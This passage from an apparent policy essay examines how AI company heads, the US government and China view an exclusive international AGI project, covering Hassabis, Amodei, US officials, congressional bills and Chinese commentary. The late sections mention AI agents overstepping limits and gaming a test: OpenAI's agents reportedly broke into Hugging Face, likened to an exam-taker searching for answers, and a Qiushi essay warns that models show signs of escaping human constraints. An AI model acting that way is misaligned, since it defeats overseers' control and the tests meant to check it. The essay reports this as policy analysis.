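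An exclusive project would also need a measure to separate what only the joint laboratory may build from what everyone else may build. Hausenloy and colleagues chose computing power, which inspectors could check more easily than perplexity.

### Hassabis and the last steps to AGI

Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, has spoken more warmly about a joint laboratory than the other company heads. In an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he said that what kept him up at night was the need for international standards and cooperation during the "final steps" to AGI, which he thought was perhaps five to ten years away. He wanted countries, companies and researchers to cooperate, and he wanted the standards to cover how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them.

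That is, at most, support for oversight. Hassabis wanted to keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it, from individuals up to "rogue nations", but a rule that did this could still let many responsible companies build it.

Hassabis went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of larger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes an account by the writer Robert Wright, gives his answer as "I think so." He went on to describe an international equivalent of CERN, where the world's best minds, including philosophers, social scientists and economists as well as technologists, would complete the final steps together.

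Together, the two halves of Hassabis's answer come close to describing an exclusive project. If every company paused work on its larger models while a joint laboratory worked on AGI, the laboratory would be the only builder during the pause. However, Chang had asked about a voluntary pause, and Hassabis did not say that the law should enforce it or that it should last until the laboratory had finished. A centre that attracted all the best scientists would leave its competitors short of staff, but their work would still be legal.

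Wright thought the answer was easy to give because nobody expected every other company to agree soon. Hassabis said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use "unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". Agreeing on minimum standards would be a much smaller step than setting up a joint laboratory, and it assumes that several developers will have to meet them.

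In April 2026 he gave the same reason for doubt, saying that the world needs more international coordination on safety, "although that's very hard with geopolitics as it is today" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He described his company as one actor alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He also said that the people making AI shouldn't come only from "20 square miles of the U.S.", which is a reason for a multinational staff but could equally be one for competing companies in several countries.

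Hassabis did not accept a legal ban on other builders in any of these three conversations. At Davos he supported a non-exclusive joint project and, if all the others agreed, a pause. His answer doesn't commit Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014 and would have to decide whether to hand its chips and researchers to an international laboratory. Perrigo thinks Google has more leverage over Hassabis than Hassabis might like to admit, because only a few technology giants have the computing power needed to build AGI.

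### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei has proposed international cooperation on AI since 2024, but with the aim of keeping democracies ahead. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, he suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure a lead in powerful AI, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. In May 2026 Anthropic likewise wrote that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing AI.

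The next month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition's duties in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and refuse to use AI for repression at home. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, admit others that met its standards, and ideally come to include the whole world.

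Amodei would use chip controls to keep democracies ahead while their companies continue to develop AI. Chip controls are also one of MAGIC's main tools, but Hausenloy and colleagues would use them to enforce a ban on training outside the joint laboratory. MacAskill's allied project would begin with a group of countries similar to Amodei's but would merge their frontier work under one developer. Amodei proposes no shared developer, so his coalition is closest to an oversight body combined with a trade bloc.

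Amodei has reasons besides rivalry with China to be wary of a single AGI developer. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust safely to governments alone or companies alone, and he wants checks on both. A government monopoly would leave companies unable to check the government. In an international project, states might check one another instead, but Amodei does not discuss that possibility.

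At home, he wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside testing found too dangerous, under rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. He added that the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He did not say what those measures would be, so he did not rule out an exclusive project as a last resort.

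His September essay on slowing down, published after the break-in, proposes three steps, all of which assume that there are several AI developers. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

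Amodei also explains why he did not support a pause in 2023. AI models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in serious ways, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is a problem for MAGIC as proposed that October, because its scientists would have started with models of about GPT-4's level. A supporter could reply that governments need years to negotiate and enforce a ban, so if they wait until models are dangerous enough to study, they may not have time to set one up.

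In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons for not wanting a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop development if it ever stopped believing that developers could build powerful AI safely.

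None of these reasons is a direct objection to an exclusive project, which would continue the research in one place. If China belonged to the project and the ban worked, no authoritarian state could get ahead alone, and members would still share the benefits. His other policies are harder to reconcile with an exclusive project. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, but a consortium with China as a full partner would have to give Chinese scientists access to the most advanced AI in the world.

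Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei doesn't fully support his claims about the danger of a Chinese lead. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The same question applies to a consortium that builds such an AI.

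The November essay outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A government would enforce the law, though only in one country, which makes it closer to OpenAI's 2023 speed limit than OpenAI's own proposal of the same day was. As a first step, Anthropic delayed training its next models by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay that morning. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which it may be for a company in a close race, but MAGIC would have required Anthropic to give up frontier training permanently.

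### Musk, Microsoft and Meta

*Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, proposed in September 2026 that the top American and Chinese firms evaluate each other's models before release. The tests might be rigorous, because competitors have a strong motive to find faults in a rival's product. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate those faults and to learn how the rival's model works. The plan would provide oversight without a new international body and would let every company keep developing its own AI.

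Altman said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Experts told Semafor that the two leaders were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement on AI at their meeting the following week. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and Altman had responded favourably to Amodei's plan for pacing AI. The heads of three competing companies therefore agreed in the same month that the industry should slow down or accept outside checks, though approving a plan in general is far from agreeing on a limit.

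Microsoft and Meta have each organised their own work on superintelligence. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a team under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", by which he means advanced AI that serves people. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* also reports that Meta had renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence. These decisions are only weak evidence against a joint project, since a company can start such a team and still support a later merger, but they do increase what each company would lose by joining one.

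### Why company heads might pass over the consortium

OpenAI's 2023 text came before MAGIC, so it cannot be a response to it. Amodei's June 2026 essay has a long section on how countries should organise the development of AI, but it mentions neither MAGIC nor any other single builder. It is plausible that executives had never heard of MAGIC, since it came from a small group of authors, even though it appeared in TIME. That would explain only why they did not mention it by name. Altman and Hassabis had each thought of a joint international project without the paper, and neither added a ban on everyone else.

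Commercial interest could explain that omission. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had nearly completed two consecutive profitable quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied to every company could protect Anthropic's lead, whereas an exclusive project would end its frontier business. The MAGIC paper included no compensation for frontier companies that lost their business this way. The six-week delay in training shows that Anthropic will accept some commercial cost for safety, but it may still refuse to close its main line of work.

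Antitrust law is a weaker explanation. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The law could therefore discourage companies from agreeing on their own to merge or pause. But American law generally allows competitors to ask the government for legislation, even if it would reduce competition, and a treaty would be an act of governments. Antitrust risk would not have stopped Altman or Amodei from telling the Security Council or Congress that they wanted a single international project.

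The company heads' public statements give more support to the explanation that they doubt a single international project would work than to the explanation that they want to protect their profits. OpenAI said in 2023 that even global surveillance might not stop others from building superintelligence. Hassabis has twice said that international politics makes cooperation difficult, and Amodei calls a pause infeasible. These statements were about related proposals, but each doubt also applies to a worldwide ban that exempts one project. The statements also suit companies that want to keep building, so they don't show that doubt matters more than money.

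The company heads may also dislike the idea of a single project. Altman and Amodei both say they fear concentrated power, and a single builder would hold more of it than any company does now. If that is their main objection, better voting rules or stronger checks on the laboratory might change their minds. If their main objection is commercial, they would have to be compensated or compelled by a government. Hassabis seems the most likely of them to join an international laboratory, since he calls it his dream, but he would first want the rest of the world to agree, and Google would have to let him leave.

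## Washington

An international body could not close the frontier programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google unless the US government acted through a law or a treaty, which it has never proposed to do. American officials and their advisers have mostly discussed how the United States can stay ahead in AI. Since 2025 officials have also rejected global governance of AI in terms broad enough to cover an exclusive international project. They were responding to things such as UN panels, European regulation and calls for a slowdown, and there is no sign that any of them had MAGIC in mind.

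### A "Manhattan Project" and the case against it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission advises on how trade with China affects American security, and congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members.

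The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The original Manhattan Project put the work under one army command, whereas this programme would pay several competitors to go faster and would let companies without a contract carry on. It would belong to one country and would not ban anyone from developing AI, so it lacks both defining features of an exclusive international project.

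Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. If AGI would shift that balance, the United States has a reason to build it first, and every rival has a reason to prevent that.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues against the programme for that second reason. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected satellites to spot a giant American AI facility easily. They thought China would attack the facility before the programme succeeded, rather than live under American dominance or risk America losing control of its AI.

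Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention, in about a sentence, an international version of the monopoly, a "CERN for AI" that they liken to the Baruch Plan. They note that it has attracted less interest from policymakers and criticise the national version instead. Prominent American security writers rarely mention the idea.

*Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes deterrence, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. Each power would watch its rivals' projects, largely through espionage. If one of them came close to a dangerous advance, such as AI that improves itself without human help, the others would sabotage it, first with cyberattacks on the training run and then, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no government would try for a monopoly. The paper also proposes keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists and building more chips in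 the United States.

Their argument about sabotage applies differently to different international projects. If the United States and China both belonged to a consortium, each would have less reason to attack it, because neither would be shut out of its results. MacAskill's allied project would exclude China at first, so China would have as much reason to sabotage it as it would an American programme, and possibly more if pooling resources gave the allies a longer lead.

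The paper argues against relying on treaties that halt AI development, because armed forces want the capabilities such treaties would ban. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The same doubt applies to the ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC. But deterrence through the threat of sabotage also requires good intelligence, since a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. A spy agency that can find a secret training run in time to attack it could also report the run as a treaty violation, though it might lack evidence it could show other governments without revealing its sources, which sabotage would not require.

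### From Paris to the General Assembly

Vice President JD Vance gave the Trump administration's first major speech on AI on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He was also suspicious of large companies that ask for safety rules, because the rules might protect them from competitors. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration even though the text proposed no monopoly or treaty, so the administration was very unlikely to consider a ban on frontier training.

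The previous administration had been friendlier to the UN. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which promoted safe and trustworthy systems but created no body to control them. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that the United States took a different tone at the Security Council in September 2025. Neither administration had supported a joint project, so the change affected voluntary cooperation more than the prospects of such a project.

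Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made his policy more concrete. Under its pillar on diplomacy and security, officials are to export American AI to allies, counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies and tighten controls on chips. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), one of the orders issued with the plan set up a programme to promote "full-stack" American AI around the world, meaning packages that include everything from hardware to finished applications.

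An exclusive project would need some of these tools, but others would make it harder to enforce. MAGIC's founders would use chip controls, enforced jointly with allies, against outsiders. But exporting complete AI systems spreads data centres across many countries, and inspectors would have to monitor all of them. The buyers would still depend on the United States for new chips and models, and Washington could use that dependence to bring them into a treaty if it wanted one.

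The best-known refusal came on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That covers an exclusive international project, which would centralise control about as much as possible. He was also rejecting far more than the UN had adopted, since the two bodies the General Assembly had just created, a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, could not give orders to developers.

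According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, he said that a flourishing future depended on "the independence and sovereignty of nations" and not on "bureaucratic management". He argued that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said stand in the way of progress. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this view to the policy, saying that officials who doubt that AI poses very large risks see little need for global rules.

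American commentators read the speech differently. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed it as notice that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Axios (2025) was more concerned, concluding that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster. The speech leaves some room for agreements, because Kratsios also spoke of "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen". He objected to international bodies with authority over the United States, and governments can make a deal without creating one.

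Officials have since repeated the position. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Four months later Helberg, who had earlier advocated a government AGI programme and was by then a senior State Department official, spoke at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on the AI supply chain. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", by which he meant contributing to new breakthroughs and leaving much of the work to markets and partners instead of trying to build every layer of the technology at home.

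In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He compared people who warn about AI with people who warn about climate change, which he called a hoax. He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", and argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. But he added that "we have to be careful".

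In the month before the speech, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, treats the speech as a rejection of international oversight. She adds that the United States had abstained when more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures. Trump had also written on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that AI needed only one safeguard, a president with a high IQ. He rejected both an exclusive project and an inspectorate, so he was plainly not comparing the two.

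Kratsios restated the policy at the Security Council the next day. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him as saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. Under MAGIC, most countries would also receive AI products without building them. Under the American offer, however, they would buy AI products from US companies and have no vote on their development.

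### What the administration accepts instead

A week after Trump's speech, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The name is misleading, because Trump signed an executive order the same day telling the government to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The one-page pact, which Trump described as "morally binding", calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

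The accord between Trump and six AI companies is not legally binding, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* considers the safeguards sensible but notes that companies don't have to adopt them. It argues that a pledge built on words like "believe" and "should" won't slow companies down while they gain more from racing ahead than they lose from a safety failure. The accord leaves all the competitors in place and asks them to police themselves. The argument for a single AGI project as a way to avoid a race starts from the same incentive problem.

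On 3 December the White House added deadlines through its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Its members would be the companies that an exclusive project would stop from developing frontier AI, so they would be unlikely to use the organisation to prepare for such a project.

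The accord does not forbid a joint project, and its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for stricter national rules. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, policymakers will treat the accord as a reason to take no further action.

The administration has been much less restrained in using its own powers. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts that government action in June 2026 took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. According to an October analysis on the Lawfare website, the models were Anthropic's and the Commerce Department had used export controls against them. Also in June, Trump signed an order on reviewing frontier models that made cooperation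 voluntary. He had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and reports that he said he wanted nothing to get in the way.

The shutdown shows that the US government can already remove a leading model from the market quickly, without a new treaty or regulator. A ban would require this ability, but it would also require stopping companies from training new models privately, which is the activity MAGIC would prohibit. The shutdown does not show that the government could do that. An international project would also have to take this power from the president or share it with other governments, and officials who have just used it may not want to give it up.

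US officials do like international groups that they lead. In October 2026 Kratsios brought together 17 countries, including the United States, to endorse the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. According to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), they pledged to give researchers more access to AI tools, scientific data, computing and experimental facilities. They also backed new ways to fund science, such as prizes and rapid grants, and more support for young researchers.

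Six of the nine founders that MacAskill proposed for his allied monopoly endorsed the declaration, while Canada, Australia and the Netherlands did not. This suggests that Washington can recruit much of the proposed membership when it asks for little. The countries did not agree to build a model together, pool their computing power in one place or restrict anyone's activities. Their declaration is compatible with a non-exclusive joint project, because a shared laboratory would be one way to give researchers more access. It offers little support for an exclusive project beyond identifying friendly governments.

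### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress want to go further than the administration. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, an AI policy outlet, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some harms their models cause. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

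All three would regulate several competing developers, so they are national versions of an oversight body. But they would also give the United States some of the powers it would need to join an exclusive project. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined the United States imposing a domestic moratorium before negotiating a treaty, and a regulator that can block models or limit their progress could help enforce such a moratorium. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing this because its power over the pace of progress could restrain development before a model was ready for release.

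Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and draw up options for Congress, including "potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arrive. Nationalisation might produce a single American developer. That developer could later become the American contribution to an international project, but it could just as easily become the national programme that *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against.

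Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. A treaty would be even harder to approve, because it needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Congress could instead approve an international agreement by ordinary majorities, as it has done for trade deals, but the president would normally have to negotiate it first.

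### Americans who want international rules

Many American experts reject the administration's position but do not want a single AGI developer either. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Beatrice Walton call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. They treat the company heads' warnings as the reason to act, while Trump dismissed such warnings. International regulation could mean anything from reporting duties to a ban, so their call only loosely supports the legal restrictions that an exclusive project would need.

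The Atlantic Council's *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026) called for the threat of frontier AI to be at the top of the two presidents' agenda. The Atlantic Council is an established Washington think tank, so this is some evidence that worry about the race had spread beyond AI safety groups. But the two countries could rethink how they run the race and still stay in it. Rasser, writing for a national security readership, makes a different criticism of the government, asking for options between inaction and a shutdown. He is concerned with how Washington should use its power over American models, which it would have to decide even if it rejected every international plan.

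Some dissenters are on the president's own side of politics, including Steve Bannon, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Hawley. Both are nationalists and would probably be among the last to hand American technology to an international laboratory. So far, fear of superintelligence in the United States has led to more support for stopping its development than for sharing it with other countries.

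### Would American leadership answer the objections?

Trump and Kratsios have objected to control by others, and a US-led project would give the United States far more control than MAGIC would. MacAskill designed his plan partly with this objection in mind, but it still lets the other founders block major decisions. An official who mainly fears the UN, where China and Russia have vetoes, might accept it, but one who thinks only Americans should decide such questions would refuse.

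The second attitude has a precedent in Intelsat, which the United States helped to found in 1964. An American company, Comsat, held about 61 per cent of it, and the government accepted an international organisation because it expected to dominate it. But in 1984 President Reagan decided that competing satellite systems were in the national interest, and American companies began to enter the market. An exclusive AI project would have to survive similar pressure from companies with far more money at stake.

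The economic growth argument against a single project would apply almost as strongly if the United States led it. Basu reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was planning a share sale that could value it at more than $2 trillion, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Much of that value depends on the expectation that both companies will keep building better models, so a law that reserved frontier training for a joint body would hurt them no matter who chaired its board. Raising the threshold at which training is restricted would reduce the harm, as would letting the companies sell the project's models, but neither would satisfy a president who thinks that any restriction gets in the way.

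The American lead over China gives Washington a reason to merge American companies, but much less reason to invite allies. According to Abecassis and colleagues' blueprint, the United States had about 4.7 times China's computing power in October 2025, and adding all the other G7 countries would have raised that to about 5 times. A national project could therefore have nearly the same advantage in chips without giving allies any votes. The allies' chipmaking machines are a stronger reason to include them, but the United States already has some control over those machines through export rules. If China were a full member, the project would end the American lead by design, and the objection to sharing control would be close to absolute.

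Trump has called the existential threat a hoax, and without that threat there is little reason to accept the drawbacks of a monopoly, even one led by the United States. This may be the administration's most important objection, although officials talk more about sovereignty. A serious accident could weaken it quickly, but the break-in at Hugging Face was not enough. Trump gave his speech two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

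*Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises distrust of verification, but officials barely mention it in their speeches, where they reject global control mostly without discussing whether it could work. An allied project would need to verify only its own members, which share intelligence and have open courts and newspapers. It would avoid the problem of trusting China by leaving China free to compete. A worldwide ban would bring that problem back, and an American majority on the board would not help inspectors find a hidden data centre in another country.

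Martin and Kelly (2026) dispute the premise in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, arguing that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Such checks would also have to apply to American companies, which have valuable secrets to protect. The United States has accepted that kind of intrusion before, in return for the same access abroad. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, for thirteen years.

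## Beijing and the talks with Washington

An exclusive project could not work without China, because Chinese companies train models close to the frontier and would take the lead if a ban left them out. China's government has supported UN-based governance of AI since 2023 and regularly calls for keeping AI under human control, which makes it sound more open to the idea than Washington. But it also insists that every country has a right to develop AI, and an exclusive project would take that right away. China's main official statements on AI don't mention MAGIC or any other plan for a single AGI developer, so any claim about Beijing's view of such a plan is an inference.

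### Equal rights to develop AI

Xi Jinping announced China's proposals for international AI rules in October 2023, five days after the MAGIC paper appeared. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", as well as "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The obvious target was the United States, which had tightened controls on advanced chip sales to China the day before Xi's announcement.

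An exclusive project could be compatible with equal rights if every country gave up the same right. But MAGIC's founders would deny chips to any country that stayed out, and Beijing already complains about that kind of pressure. The Initiative's objections apply even more strongly to MacAskill's allied monopoly, which China could join only after others had designed it.

The Initiative also calls on countries to share AI knowledge and release AI technologies as open source, whereas MAGIC would keep its most advanced research secret. China could drop the open-source demand in a negotiation, and would have to do so to accept MAGIC as written.

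Other parts of the text would suit an oversight body. The ministry wants AI tested according to its level of risk. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution "to govern AI", but does not suggest that this institution should build AI. It also wants governments to decide by consensus, move gradually and respect differences in national policy. If consensus means that no government objects, China or the United States could block any order to stop a training run.

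### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from the same conference, describes AI as "an international public good". A consortium owned by many states would partly address Li's concern, but he might still have called MAGIC an exclusive game, because few of its members would do the research.

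As a remedy, Li proposed a new organisation for cooperation on AI, and China had a signed agreement for it within a year. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organisation will be headquartered there and will be formally independent of any one government.

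The founding agreement gives the organisation the job of promoting international cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". This is a coordinating role, and the stated purposes do not include building models or stopping others from building them. Xi called the organisation China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He was asking for every country to have a say in making the rules, rather than a share in a laboratory.

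The members could later decide to train a model together. The project would be non-exclusive, because an organisation without the United States could not shut down OpenAI or Anthropic. For now, the members are more likely to want help with computing power and with training their own specialists than a treaty that forbids them to develop frontier AI.

### Why China wants global rules and its own AI

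China gives up little by supporting UN governance, and in return it gets a say in rules for American technology, goodwill among developing countries and a stronger case against export controls. Abandoning national AI development would be a far greater sacrifice, and state media explicitly rule it out. In *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a November 2026 commentary on the Pax Silica grouping, Science and Technology Daily staff reporters wrote that China will not "surrender control over critical technologies and capabilities to others". They were attacking an agreement among ten countries to coordinate on supply chains, which is far milder than a monopoly. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* likewise praises China's chip industry for keeping "the initiative in AI development in its own hands", though the article is mainly about international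 cooperation.

A newspaper commentary is not a negotiating position, but both papers are under state or Party control, and both present national control alongside global governance without treating the two as contradictory. They are compatible if governance means common rules for separate national industries. They conflict only when the rules require countries to give up building their own AI.

Under MAGIC, Beijing, like Washington, would have to stop the main work of its best AI companies. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order, describes Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses about 104 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or piece of text. Kimi K3 would therefore have passed MAGIC's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>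 FLOP after about 1.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion tokens in 2024.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish the weights of their leading models, which has attracted customers. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, notes that Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, in February 2026 to a majority in September. Beijing therefore has a strong commercial reason to let these companies continue.

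China's shortage of chips, however, gives Beijing reasons to favour a halt or a consortium. A worldwide halt would stop the Americans from using their much larger supply to pull further ahead. Full membership in a consortium would give Chinese scientists access to frontier research, which chip controls now make harder for them to do. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators agreed before the September 2026 summit that further American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If China's leaders share that confidence, they would see less to gain from a halt.

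### The warning in *Qiushi*

The strongest Chinese statement on losing control of AI appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing writes that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival, and that no country can contain such dangers alone.

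Hausenloy and colleagues started from nearly the same premises and proposed a single laboratory and a ban. Qing instead argues that governments should respect each sovereign state's right to choose how it governs AI, avoid imposing one regulatory template and leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Qing also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but doesn't say where they should be. Qing concludes that no single country or mechanism could solve the problem in one step.

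A red line could in theory be a ban on superintelligence. The essay does not suggest that an international laboratory should be exempt from such a ban, and its warning against relying on one mechanism is hard to reconcile with a monopoly on building AGI.

Outside readers disagree about how much the essay reveals about official thinking. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a policy shift, and that it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on human survival eleven days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors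 were evidently comfortable with it.

An earlier commentary on the same website supports the view that Beijing worries about losing control of AI but wants to keep building it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), compared them to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong considered loss of control a real risk and partly blamed America's market-led approach, but wrote that the answer was never to refuse to develop or use AI, but to speed up governance while developing it. This position rejects a general halt. It doesn't address a halt that exempts one laboratory, although such a plan would still require China to stop its own frontier work.

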